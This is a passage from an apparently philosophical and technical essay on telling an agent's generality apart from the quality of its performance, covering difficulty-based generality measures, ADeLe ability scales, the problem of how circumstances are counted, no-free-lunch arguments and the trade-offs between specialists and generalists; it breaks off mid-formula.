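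Difficulty is more complicated when it is based on other agents' results. A comparison of 23 AI systems on 45 Atari games derived difficulty from the systems' rankings. To do this, the researchers turned each game into several pass-or-fail tasks, such as reaching a modest score and reaching a high one. Few systems reach the high score, so it counts as the harder task. Playing the same game better therefore counts as succeeding at a harder task, which makes quality part of capability. This method also makes the measure depend on a population of agents again, which it was meant to avoid.

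The paper reports 13 correlations between generality and capability, partly to test Spearman's law of diminishing returns, the hypothesis that *g* is weaker in more able groups. Eleven of them lie between −0.17 and 0.32. The other two are 0.92 for object recognition and −0.32 for the irises. So capability and measured generality are different properties, even if some of the correlations are unreliable.

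### Evenness is not coverage

Capability and measured generality don't correspond to quality and coverage. Suppose there are equally many tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10. All four agents in the first table then solve half of the tasks, so their coverage is the same, but their normalised generality ranges from the highest possible value to the lowest. If each task is either passed or failed, coverage in this example equals capability divided by 10. Capability is therefore closer than measured generality to the 2014 proposal's idea of generality. Measured generality describes whether an agent's failures fall on the hardest tasks, which the proposal did not mention.

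Measured generality also doesn't count domains. The paper treats this as an advantage, because any list of domains is open to dispute. But a program tested only on Go problems would score +1 if it solved all of them up to some difficulty and none beyond. The iris classifiers only sort flowers, and their mean was 0.75 or 0.84, while people solving mazes averaged 0.31. The classifiers clearly don't have more range than the people, despite their higher scores.

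In a broad test, an agent that neglects a whole domain usually fails some easy tasks and loses generality, as the arithmetic-progression programs did. But the measure doesn't show why generality was lost. An agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty might be a specialist that solves every numerical problem and no verbal ones, or an unreliable all-rounder that gets half of each kind wrong. Both have a normalised generality of 0, though an employer hiring a bookkeeper would much prefer the specialist.

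Measuring breadth directly would require an agreed list of domains. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents that use tools and take actions, defines generalizability as consistently high performance across different instructions, tasks, environments and domains, especially ones outside an agent's specialised training. The survey found no standard hierarchy of tasks for measuring it. One research team may call an agent generalizable because it can move objects in various indoor rooms, and another because it can use travel and shopping websites. Zhang and colleagues suggest building a hierarchy from official classifications of industries. A team would then have to say that its agent handles, for example, ticket booking, which falls under travel, which in turn falls under web tasks. This would make claims about coverage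 easier to compare, but measured breadth would depend on how the classifications divide up the economy.

Quality has a similar problem, because the success curve can combine it with coverage. The formulas allow partial marks, so an average of 0.5 at some difficulty could mean that the agent solved half the tasks perfectly or solved all of them half as well as possible. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), a set of working notes with an early version of the measure, avoids this by counting a task as accomplished only if the expected result reaches a threshold. Hernández-Orallo adds that changing the threshold changes the difficulty and is "actually like having another task". This removes the ambiguity but, as with the Atari games, turns better solutions into additional tasks.

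Capability also depends on the units of difficulty, even if everyone agrees which tasks are harder. Hernández-Orallo points out that switching to a logarithmic scale changes the area under the curve. A simpler example is to replace each difficulty *h* with *h*²/10. The scale still runs from 0 to 10 and the tasks stay in the same order, but a task of difficulty 5 now has a difficulty of 2.5. The three agents that had a capability of 5 now have different scores, although their answers haven't changed. The agent that solves everything up to that task falls to 2.5, the one that solves half the tasks at every difficulty stays at 5, and the one that solves only the harder tasks rises to 7.5.

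The normalised measure of generality changes less under this kind of stretching. Those three agents keep their values of +1, 0 and −1, and the value for the agent whose success falls steadily drops only from 0.82 to about 0.77. But a disagreement about which tasks are harder can change the measure drastically, as in the iris example. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues hoped that researchers might eventually develop a universal measure of difficulty for all tasks.

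### General scales of difficulty

Some of the same researchers have since worked on difficulty scales that apply to almost any question put to a language model. Their main tool is ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* introduced it and appeared in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the first version as containing 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, each rated on 18 scales. The scales include logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of natural science, according to *Scales++* (2025), which uses them to choose smaller test sets.

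A language model assigns the ratings by following written rubrics. A rating of 0 means that the question makes a negligible demand on an ability, and 5 or more means a very high demand. Because difficulty is a list of 18 numbers instead of one, there is no need to decide whether a hard chemistry question is harder than a hard logic puzzle unless the scales are combined.

To predict whether a system will succeed at a new task, researchers first run it on the rated questions to see how its success changes with each kind of demand. They then rate the new task's demands, and a statistical model compares these with the system's abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a high jumper. Her 85% success rate is of little use unless we know how high the bars were. If she can reliably clear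 two metres and no more, we can predict that she will fail at three.

Their own version begins with 18 abilities that matter in most workplaces, such as working memory and planning. For each ability a task requires, they subtract the required level from the system's level. They then combine these margins and convert the result into a probability of success. Ignoring a constant they fit for each system, a combined margin of 0 means a 50% chance, +1 means 73% and −1 means 27%.

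The prediction depends on how the margins are combined. Suppose a system is at level 4 in factual memory and level 1 in planning, and a new task demands level 2 in both. The margins are +2 and −1. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, the average margin of 0.5 gives the system a 62% chance of success. If the weakest ability limits the whole task, the margin is −1 and the chance is 27%. This is the question of compensability again, but here it concerns success at a single task, so evidence can help to answer it. Prunty and colleagues use a formula adjustable between these two extremes, and they chose its setting by checking how well the method recovered the known abilities of simulated agents.

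This method comes closer to measuring coverage than the 2021 measure does. Given a list of tasks with rated demands, one could calculate the share on which a system's predicted chance of success exceeds a threshold such as 90%, without running the system on any of them. The list would still have to represent the circumstances that matter. The method is less useful for measuring quality, because it records each answer only as right or wrong. Two systems that pass the same task get the same result even if one found a much better solution.

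Separating the abilities also proved difficult. Prunty and colleagues had two language models rate how much each of more than 19,000 benchmark questions demanded of 18 abilities. The models hardly agreed on which questions needed attention and self-control, or prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both abilities. They then merged the other 16 into eight groups because hard questions tend to demand many abilities at once. When a system fails such a question, the data can't show which of those abilities it is weak in. No question reached level 5 on any of the merged scales and few reached level 4, so the results reveal little about the upper limits of strong systems.

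For real jobs, the researchers had no rated tasks, so they asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most for their main activities and used the answers as weights. The resulting scores can rank systems for a type of work, but they don't estimate a probability of success, because an ability can be very important to a job that requires only a modest level of it.

Another obstacle is that levels on different scales may not be equivalent. ADeLe's designers assumed that with each step up a scale, the share of the world's population who could succeed would fall about tenfold. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tested this assumption with human results from school assessments, reasoning tests and other sources. Because the people tested were not typical of the world's population, the researchers used language models to estimate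 how the whole population would have done on each question.

The drop per level was about 32 for volume (roughly, how much material a task involves), 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, rather than ten. For comprehension it was close to 1, which means that questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people. Romero and colleagues conclude that the levels on some scales need to be moved, and that the comprehension scale needs harder questions at its top levels.

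These figures depend on the accuracy of the estimates behind them. There are no true results for the world's population to check them against, but the researchers tested the language models on a simpler problem, predicting how everyone who took a test had done from the results of one subgroup, such as the younger participants. On a set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On an international school test of mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroup's unadjusted results had a higher correlation, about 0.83.

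Even if the figures are only roughly right, they complicate any comparison of breadth between systems. If a system improved equally on every scale, by two levels, the share of people who could match it would, by these estimates, fall by a factor of about 290 on attention and 26 on knowledge, and would hardly change on comprehension.

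## Is the distinction real, or does it depend on how circumstances are counted?

Coverage is a share of circumstances, so calculating it requires deciding what counts as one circumstance. Suppose a treatment used to cure 80% of people with some disease, and an improved version cures 95%. If the disease is one circumstance, the new version is a better solution to it. If each patient is a circumstance, the new version covers 15 more circumstances in every hundred. The same result can be described either way, so the difference between a more general mind and a better one may depend only on how circumstances are counted.

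### Splitting and merging

Anyone can redescribe any gain in quality like this. The trick is to replace a circumstance in which scores run from 0 to 1 with many pass-or-fail circumstances, each of which requires a slightly higher score than the one before. An agent that scored 0.8 passes 80% of them, and one that scored 0.95 passes 95%. In symbols, any score *q* satisfies

q = ∫₀¹ [q ≥ t] dt

where *t* is the required score, and the bracket equals 1 if the agent reaches it and 0 if it doesn't. With equal weights, the average score over a list of circumstances is therefore the same number as coverage over the longer list.

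This erases the difference between the two practice programmes in the four-skills example, where only filling the gap widened coverage at a threshold of 2. Suppose we split each skill into three circumstances, one each for reaching levels 1, 2 and 3. The person starts at levels 0, 1, 2 and 2, and so succeeds in 5 of 12 circumstances. After either programme the person succeeds in 7, so both programmes widen coverage by the same amount.

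Conversely, merging circumstances can make a gain in generality count as a gain in quality. Suppose a job needs all four skills, and we treat it as a single circumstance scored by the total out of 12. Filling the gap in the weakest skill then raises the quality of the work from 5/12 to 7/12. People often merge circumstances this way in everyday speech. When the baker learns to make bread as well as cakes, her customers may say that she has become a better baker.

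Splitting a circumstance into finer cases lets us count better quality as wider coverage only if we choose a suitable threshold for success. Suppose a new treatment cures the same 80 patients in every hundred as the old one but spares them a painful recovery. If success means a cure, the new treatment succeeds with no more patients than the old one. It succeeds with more only if we add a stricter standard, such as a cure without pain. Someone who wants to resist redescribing quality as coverage can therefore insist on one threshold, but then has to explain why it is the right one.

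Regrouping can also reverse a comparison between two agents. In an example that accompanies the difficulty-based measure of generality, two agents attempt six tasks, each made up of four items marked right or wrong. Both get 15 of the 24 items right, so both average 0.625. One agent's task scores have a variance of 0.016, because it gets at least half the items right in every task. The other's have a variance of 0.203, because it fails two tasks completely. The first agent looks more general when the items are grouped by task, but when they are grouped into four domains, it gets every item in one domain wrong.

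Suppose the tasks are exam papers, each with one question on each of algebra, geometry, logic and probability, and the agents are two students, Ana and Ben. Ana scores 0.75 on three papers and 0.5 on the other three. She can't do probability, and her three other mistakes are in three different subjects. Ben scores 1 on three papers, 0.75 on a fourth and 0 on the last two. If the pass mark is 0.5, their results are as follows.

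| What counts as a circumstance | Ana passes | Ben passes | Variance of Ana's scores | Variance of Ben's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paper | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.016 | 0.203 |
| A subject | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.130 | 0.005 |
| A single question | 15 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 0.234 | 0.234 |

Ana is more general if we count papers, Ben is more general if we count subjects, and they tie if we count questions. Changing the pass mark can't settle which of these to count. Sorting the questions by difficulty would favour Ben, because the agent he stands for does well on easy items and much worse on hard ones. The agent Ana stands for is equally unreliable at every level. But we would then be making a choice about difficulty instead of a choice about groups.

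### No neutral list

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that there is no correct list of circumstances. If there were, these reversals would show only that people sometimes use the wrong list. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by the achievement of goals in environments, but they see no non-arbitrary way to sort all possible goals and environments into types and weight each type. One plausible scoring model could put a system's intelligence at 3.56, and an equally plausible model could give a very different answer.

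People who write such lists also tend to favour their own strengths. Humans do well at human tasks in human surroundings, but most of our plans would quickly fail in the deep sea or interstellar space, and we can't detect electrical fields in water. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that calling a self-driving car unintelligent because it does badly in a chess tournament may be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for coping badly in its environment.

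Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, make a similar point with two imaginary toolmakers. Fred lives in the Stone Age and, after years of training, makes the best axes of his time. George lives in the year 3000 and makes far better tools by pushing a few buttons. George would beat Fred on any modern aptitude test, but he would have no such advantage on a test of the skills people needed in Fred's world. Neither test is neutral, and combining them would require choosing how much weight to give each.

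One seemingly neutral way to count tasks is to treat two as different if the mathematical description of one doesn't reduce to that of the other. Barack and Jaegle object that theorists can describe the same task in different ways, and that many different tasks may have the same formal description. Noughts and crosses, for instance, has the same structure as a game in which two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Many adults who never lose at noughts and crosses would struggle with the number game. A maths exam can also demand different skills depending on whether calculators are allowed, even if the questions are the same.

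Their most radical suggestion is that a collection of tests meant to measure general intelligence "defines a specific task", which is to do as well as possible on that collection. They apply this even to an infinite set of weighted environments, such as Legg and Hutter's. On this view, an agent that gets the top score has shown that it is very good at one task, and any further claim about its abilities needs separate evidence.

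That is a good reason to distrust a total score as evidence of generality, but the tests are still distinct. Counting a decathlon as one event makes sense for awarding a medal, but a coach planning next year's training needs to know which of the ten disciplines the athlete is weak in.

### Choosing a division

The best reply to the redescription argument is that the distinction becomes definite once someone chooses, for a given purpose, how to divide up the circumstances and what score counts as handling one. If the circumstances are exam papers and the pass mark is 0.5, Ana's coverage is 6 of 6, and anyone who accepts those terms should get the same answer. Raising her score on one paper from 0.5 to 0.75 would then improve quality without changing coverage.

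Barack and Jaegle illustrate the point about thresholds with two men who have Alzheimer's disease and no notes or phone to guide them. Otto wants to reach a museum in Manhattan. He takes wrong turns and doubles back, but the regular street grid limits his search, so he gets there eventually. Wotto is lost in the woods, where nothing limits his search, and he can't find his car. If navigating means reaching the destination eventually, only Otto can do it. A stricter standard, such as arriving within an hour, might exclude both. There can be objective reasons for choosing a standard, such as the museum's closing time.

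Consistent with this reply, Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that general intelligence is a matter of degree and always relative to the goals and environments of interest. They also accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by almost any plausible standard. So some comparisons hold even without a single correct list of circumstances. If one agent does at least as well as another in each of the smallest circumstances, it still does at least as well when those circumstances are merged and their scores averaged, whatever the weights. The ranking can depend on the list when the agents have different strengths, as Ana and Ben do.

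Some divisions are also better than others for reasons other than taste. Suppose 15 more patients in every hundred recover because the treatment now gives every patient a 95% chance of a cure instead of 80%. Nobody can say beforehand which patients will make up the extra 15, so we can sort patients into successes and failures only with hindsight. Before treatment, we can say only that every patient's odds have improved, which is a gain in quality even if we count each patient as a separate circumstance.

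Now suppose that the old version always worked for the 80% of patients with one variant of a gene and never worked for anyone else. The new version also cures everyone with a second variant, who make up another 15%. This is a gain in coverage, because the treatment now works for a kind of patient it never helped before. Since a blood test can identify each patient's variant in advance, doctors have a reason to withhold the treatment from the remaining 5%, for whom it is useless. They would have no such reason if every patient had a 95% chance of being cured.

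The overall cure rate rises from 80% to 95% in both cases, so the cure rate alone can't show which kind of gain took place. But there is still a fact about which it was, and that fact doesn't depend on how circumstances are counted. A useful boundary between circumstances marks a difference that exists before the result and helps to predict it. Redescribing a better score as more passes on ever stricter pass marks is therefore uninformative, because it doesn't identify any new kind of problem that the agent can now solve.

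By this standard, subjects are a better division than papers for predicting Ana's results, because she will probably fail the next question on probability whichever paper it appears in. Papers may be more informative for Ben, since he scored nothing on two of them, perhaps because they were harder or because he was ill that day. A division that predicts one agent's results well may therefore hide another's weaknesses, and comparing the two agents may require more than one division.

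This matters more for comparisons between people and AI systems, because AI systems can fail where humans would not expect a boundary between circumstances. Researchers can change a photograph too slightly for people to notice and still make an image-labelling program give the wrong answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the image that humans can't see, though some critics take such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. A person would count recognising a strawberry in the original and altered photographs as one circumstance, but for the program they may be two, and it can be excellent at one and hopeless at the other. A list of circumstances based on human categories would either average the two results or include only ordinary photographs and miss the weakness.

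The purpose of the comparison further narrows the choice of how to divide circumstances. A health service that wants as many cures as possible can treat the disease as one circumstance, while a laboratory deciding what to work on next needs to know which kinds of patient remain uncured. Whoever makes the comparison should also fix the division before seeing the results, since otherwise Ana's supporters will count papers and Ben's will count subjects. If several reasonable divisions remain, it is sensible to try them all. A claim that one agent is more general deserves much more confidence if it holds under every division. If it doesn't, one can still say in which respects each agent is broader.

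### If every mind can compute everything

Another objection accepts that we can divide up circumstances but denies that a mind could handle any that humans can't. A person with a pencil and enough paper and time can carry out the steps of any computer program, and so can solve any problem that a program can. A member of the 2014 reading group made this point about Bostrom's chapter and wondered whether a quality superintelligence would be more than a radically faster human.

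The physicist David Deutsch defends a stronger version in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that anyone can explain. Another mind might think faster or hold more in memory, but people can make up for this with computers and other tools. Deutsch therefore rejects the idea of a mind that could grasp explanations permanently beyond human reach. His claim goes further than the argument about pencil and paper, because someone can follow every step of a program without understanding what it does. If he is right, people can already handle every circumstance in the sense that matters most to him.

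Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly over much the same issue in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, an AI researcher who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but described human brains and the large AI models known as foundation models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and Hassabis argued that such an architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

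In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper arguing for specialised AI, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) answer that this misses the point. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, and argue that even if they are, a brain with finite memory, time and attention can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

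Only a tiny fraction of possible rules are short enough to write down. Suppose a rule gives a yes or no answer to every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and an arbitrary rule needs a separate answer for each. A few rules are short, such as "answer yes if most of the facts are true", but nearly all have no pattern that would shorten the list of answers. Writing down one of those would take about 10³⁰ bits, vastly more than all the data people have ever stored.

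This supports LeCun's claim about the fraction, but neither the fraction nor Hassabis's theoretical limit helps us compare minds. A toddler, a great scientist and any superintelligence someone might build all cover practically none of the possible rules. With unlimited time and paper, anyone who can follow written instructions can compute everything computable. Both measures also include vast numbers of problems that nobody will ever want to solve. To say that the scientist is more general than the toddler, we need a list of circumstances that someone has reason to care about and a limit on the available resources.

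In the argument about chess, the two sides addressed different questions. LeCun argued that humans aren't general, citing how terrible they are at chess because they lack the memory to search through enough moves. Goldfeder and colleagues add that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human player ever, is good only by human standards. Hassabis answered that it is amazing that people invented chess at all, and that Carlsen has finite memory and limited time to decide. In the terms of the 2014 proposal, LeCun's example is mainly about quality. Humans cover chess if the threshold is playing a sensible game, but not if it is matching the best programs. Hassabis then changed the circumstance from playing chess to inventing it.

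Whether a person can play chess as well as a program depends partly on the time allowed. The If Anyone Builds It website, which distinguishes human generality from universality, says that humans can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs, "at least within the time limits of the game". Suppose a chess program needs ten billion simple steps to choose a move, which a laptop can carry out in a few seconds. A person working through the same program on paper, at one step per second without sleeping, would need about 317 years. She would eventually play the same move as the laptop, but long after running out of time.

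She would also need someone to give her the program, because being able to carry out any program doesn't mean she can find the right one. If she had some way to check answers, she could in principle try all possible programs, starting with the shortest, until one gave good answers. But there are roughly 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, which is about the length of 125 letters of text. A brilliant problem-solver differs from someone who merely follows instructions largely in being able to find a workable method without such a search. Unlimited time removes that difference, and it also removes differences in the quality of solutions. For example, a chess player who could examine every possible game would always choose the best move available.

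In many circumstances, the deadline is part of the problem. A driver who takes an hour to work out when to brake will crash before she has an answer. The word "can" in the 2014 proposal therefore has to mean "can within a stated amount of time and memory". Otherwise the proposal would count a patient clerk with a rulebook as the equal of every other mind.

Setting a time limit brings back the problem of speed, because a faster mind can get through more circumstances in an hour. One way to test whether two minds differ only in speed is to give the slower one proportionally more time. If it is ten times slower, it passes the test if it catches up when given ten times as long. The woman with the chess program passes, since she matches the laptop exactly if she has 317 years per move. A beginner without a program probably wouldn't beat a grandmaster even if she had a month for each move and he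 had a few minutes. In principle she could close the gap by working through every possible continuation, but she would need so much more time that it would no longer be useful to call the difference one of speed. There is no exact point at which this happens, so anyone who makes the comparison has to choose a cutoff.

The comparison also has to specify which tools each mind has. Barack and Jaegle argue that ability belongs to an agent together with its surroundings. In their example, a man with Otto's condition finds his way much more reliably when he carries a notebook of directions. Similarly, a person with a computer can do things that the same person can't do with a pencil. This helps Deutsch's case, because humanity's tools keep improving and his claim is about what people can eventually understand. He may be right, but a mind that can solve a problem now, with the tools it has, can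 still handle more circumstances today than one that would first have to spend a century inventing better tools.

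## Does wider coverage cost quality, or bring it?

If a baker who makes only cakes takes up bread, she has less time to practise cakes, so her cakes may get worse. They may also get better, because working with bread teaches her how flour behaves. Developers face the same uncertainty when they decide whether to train one AI system for many tasks or a separate system for each. Since the 1960s, researchers have argued both that wider coverage lowers quality and that it raises it.

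### General methods and weak methods

In a 1969 article on ill-structured problems, the AI researcher Allen Newell argued that more general problem-solving methods tend to be weaker. *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, by Bennett and Dietterich, explains that by generality he meant the range of problems a method applies to, and by power how efficiently it solves them. Newell reasoned that each extra assumption about a problem gives a method more to exploit.

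Suppose we want the whole number whose square is 1,764. A very general procedure tries 1, 2, 3 and so on, squares each number and stops at 42. To solve a different problem, such as finding the smallest number divisible by both 7 and 11, we only need to change the check it applies to each candidate. A procedure for taking square roots goes straight to 42 but can't solve the other problem. Bennett and Dietterich describe this kind of improvement as moving knowledge out of the test, which recognises a solution, and into the generator, which proposes candidates. The resulting procedure wastes less work on wrong answers but is harder to reuse.

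Newell's "power" is closer to speed than to quality. But under a time limit, a slow method often gives a worse answer or none, so on his view breadth lowers quality whenever time is short. Bennett and Dietterich didn't regard the trade-off as a law, and hoped that a full theory of methods might lead researchers to some that were both general and efficient.

DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, shows how much specific knowledge can narrow a search. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gives the figures for one formula, C₂₀H₄₃N. Geometry alone allows 42,867,912 arrangements of the atoms. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form reduce these to 14,715,814, and rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum, which records the weights of a molecule's fragments, reduce them to 1,284,792. Some basic chemistry and rules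 for a second kind of spectrum leave only one. A general search through all 43 million would need far more computing to find the same molecule.

In 1971, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg reported that the general procedures in their DENDRAL program could solve some problems but were weak and inefficient, so the team added specialist routines for particular families of molecules. This fitted what other researchers called the "big switch hypothesis", which holds that a system achieves generality by collecting many specialists and switching between them. Human expertise also seemed to support the hypothesis, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist, and expertise in one field transfers only slightly to another.

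But DENDRAL also needed its general procedures for molecules outside the families that its specialists covered. The team then wrote a second program that used the general theory of mass spectrometry to create new specialists automatically. For one sulphur compound with twelve carbon atoms, the resulting rules reduced 6,045 possible structures to 36 using the mass spectrum, and to one with additional data. So a broad theory produced high-quality results in a narrow field, without a chemist having to supply the rules for each family.

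Feigenbaum and colleagues compared this with how organisations make decisions. Following the economist Herbert Simon, they noted that organisations develop standard procedures for frequent decisions and use general problem-solving for one-off decisions. How useful it is to specialise therefore depends partly on how often the same problem returns.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The best-known mathematical argument against general methods is the no-free-lunch theorem. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. For any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂ that never check the same candidate twice,

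Σ P(y | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(y | f, m, a₂), summed over every possible problem f

Here a problem *f* assigns a score to each candidate, *m* is the number of candidates a method has checked, and *y* is the list of their scores. P is the probability that the method finds that list.

If three boxes can each either contain a prize or be empty, there are eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens the left box and then the middle one finds at least one prize in six of the eight. Someone who starts from the right also succeeds in six, and so does someone who chooses the second box according to what was in the first. No strategy does better than these, because when all eight arrangements count equally, opening one box reveals nothing about the others.

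Now suppose that whenever a box contains a prize, so does every box to its right. Only four arrangements are possible: no prizes, one on the right, two on the right, or three. If these are equally likely and we may open one box, opening the rightmost box finds a prize in three cases out of four, and opening the leftmost in only one. The theorem no longer applies because the problems have a pattern that a method can exploit.

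Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that no AI could be good at everything computable, and that specialists will beat generalists. Their argument depends on the averaging assumption, which they don't mention. An agent that learns from the regularities of the physical world loses little by doing badly on problems that lack them, since nobody meets most of those problems. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post that is otherwise sceptical of generality, calls the theorems uninteresting for much the same reason, saying that we need an intelligence that performs well in most environments, not all. Strictly, this has to mean most of the environments that people encounter, because most possible environments are patternless.

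The theorem doesn't favour specialists either. Averaged over every possible problem, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins does no better than one that guesses. It beats guessing on real proteins because its assumptions fit them, but a broader system's assumptions might fit not only proteins but also crystals and languages. The theorem implies that a method that beats guessing on some problems must do worse than guessing on others, but those could be problems nobody cares about.

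### Finite resources

Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument that doesn't depend on a theorem. A system has limited energy, memory and training time. If its developers spread these over infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically nothing, whereas a specialist can devote them all to one task.

This is right about infinitely many unrelated tasks, but people usually want a system for a finite number of related ones. Suppose that becoming competent in any of five trades takes 30 days of training common to all five and 10 days specific to that trade. Learning one trade takes 40 days, and learning all five takes 80, not 200. Someone with 100 days could become competent in all five. A specialist with 100 days would reach competence in her one trade with 60 days left to improve at it. Shared training reduces the time needed to learn more trades, but the specialist will still be the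 best at hers if further practice in it helps more than practice in the others would.

Goldfeder and colleagues give AlphaFold as their main example of this advantage. Google DeepMind designed and trained it to predict protein structures, which it did far more accurately than earlier methods. They doubt that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either. They argue that this is consistent with the "bitter lesson", AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. As computing power grows, engineers may need to know less about proteins to build a good protein program, but the program will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

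The argument from finite resources has an important exception. A broad system could match a specialist if it developed specialised parts of its own, and some large AI models already send each input to only some of their components. From the outside, such a system would have both wide coverage and high quality. Its breadth would require a larger system instead of making its answers worse, so the argument is strongest when a developer can't make the system larger.

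To show that specialisation is a general consequence of limited resources, Goldfeder and colleagues cite biologists who hold that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one. Paul Turner and Santiago Elena tested this in *Cost of Host Radiation in an RNA Virus* (2000). They took vesicular stomatitis virus, which their laboratory normally kept in hamster cells, and grew populations of it in new hosts for 100 generations. Some populations had only human cells or only dog cells to infect, while others had both.

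Viruses that adapted to one new host tended to get worse at infecting the other, as the ecological argument predicts. But the populations that were exposed to both hosts improved on both. Both groups became less competitive in the original hamster cells, so breadth was not the reason for that loss. The experiment shows that a trade-off that appears when evolution selects for only one environment can disappear when it selects for both. A generalist can still be slightly worse on each host than a specialist, even after improving on both, so the experiment doesn't show that breadth never reduces quality.

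The analogy is also imperfect because an organism has to use the same body in every environment. A bird can't keep one beak for seeds and another for nectar, but a computer can store two programs and run whichever it needs. Goldfeder and colleagues extend the analogy to markets, in which firms that perform too poorly disappear. Competition rewards quality, but it also rewards breadth when customers prefer one supplier that does many things adequately.

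The 2014 forum post considers how much effort breadth would have to take for specialists to outperform generalists even when breadth is valuable. It describes a hypothetical mind with levels from 0 to 100 in social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and measures the mind's power by multiplying the three levels, so a low level in any one area greatly reduces the mind's power. The post then supposes that three different minds take equal effort to build.

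| Social, spatial and scientific levels | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist wins, even though the scoring favours balanced minds, because the example assumes that balance takes so much effort. Combining specialists might not help either. In the post's example, joining a mind at 100, 5, 5 with one at 5, 100, 5 produces only 21, 21, 5, which has a power of 2,205. A perfect combination would have produced 100, 100, 5, with a power of 50,000. If the effort that produced 10, 10, 10 had produced 20, 20, 20 instead, the balanced mind would have had a power of 8,000, more than either specialist or their 21, 21, 5 combination. These numbers are assumptions, so the example shows only that the answer depends on how much effort breadth takes and how well specialists work together.

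One commenter replied that humans became chemical engineers and programmers long before evolution produced any creature specialised for those jobs, which suggests that starting as a general learner and specialising later can be a very good route to expertise. The post's author answered that a modest amount of understanding and planning may achieve a lot, especially since human societies build on what earlier generations learned. This reply is compatible with the commenter's point, but it leaves open whether an even more general learner would do much better.

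### How breadth can improve quality

Lenat and Feigenbaum offered a reason why a narrow system might be worse even at its own job. Most AI programs that gave expert advice in the 1980s relied on rules about a single field. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that 50 to 1,000 such rules were often enough for competence, and attributed most of a program's success to this specific knowledge. But the programs were brittle, meaning that their performance collapsed as soon as a case went beyond their rules. For example, a program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that an old car with reddish spots had measles.

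Their *breadth hypothesis* is that intelligent performance often requires a problem-solver to fall back on more general knowledge, or to draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. An engineer faced with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics and her experience of other products by the same manufacturer. If that fails, she can think of the circuit as plumbing and look for a leak or a break. These ideas are weaker than knowledge of the circuit itself but much better than nothing.

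Analogies work, in their account, because many different events have similar causes. If every event had its own kind of cause, a likeness between circuits and plumbing would usually be a coincidence. Analogies matter most for moderately new problems. An engineer who has repaired the same circuit a hundred times doesn't need to compare it to plumbing, and a completely unfamiliar device might resemble nothing she knows.

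Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded that they had less evidence for the breadth hypothesis than for the value of specific knowledge. Their best examples came from language. To understand "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", a reader has to know that people travel by air and that statues of that size don't. To understand that a box is in a pen, the reader has to know that the pen is probably an enclosure. Any one page may need only a few such facts, but the next page will need others. In the terms of the 2014 proposal, understanding a newspaper is a single circumstance, but doing it well takes knowledge from many fields.

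But a mind can have broad knowledge without broad coverage. A translator of sea stories has to know what an anchor is for, but doesn't have to be able to sail. The breadth hypothesis therefore supports giving a specialist a wide education more directly than it supports making the specialist do many jobs. However, a system that learns mainly by practising tasks, as neural networks do, gets a wide education largely by doing many jobs.

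A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. For each task, one direction of adjustment reduces the error fastest. Call these directions *g*₁ and *g*₂ for two tasks, each written as a list with one number per weight. If the network takes a small step of size η in both directions at once, then approximately

change in error on task 1 = −η (g₁·g₁ + g₁·g₂)

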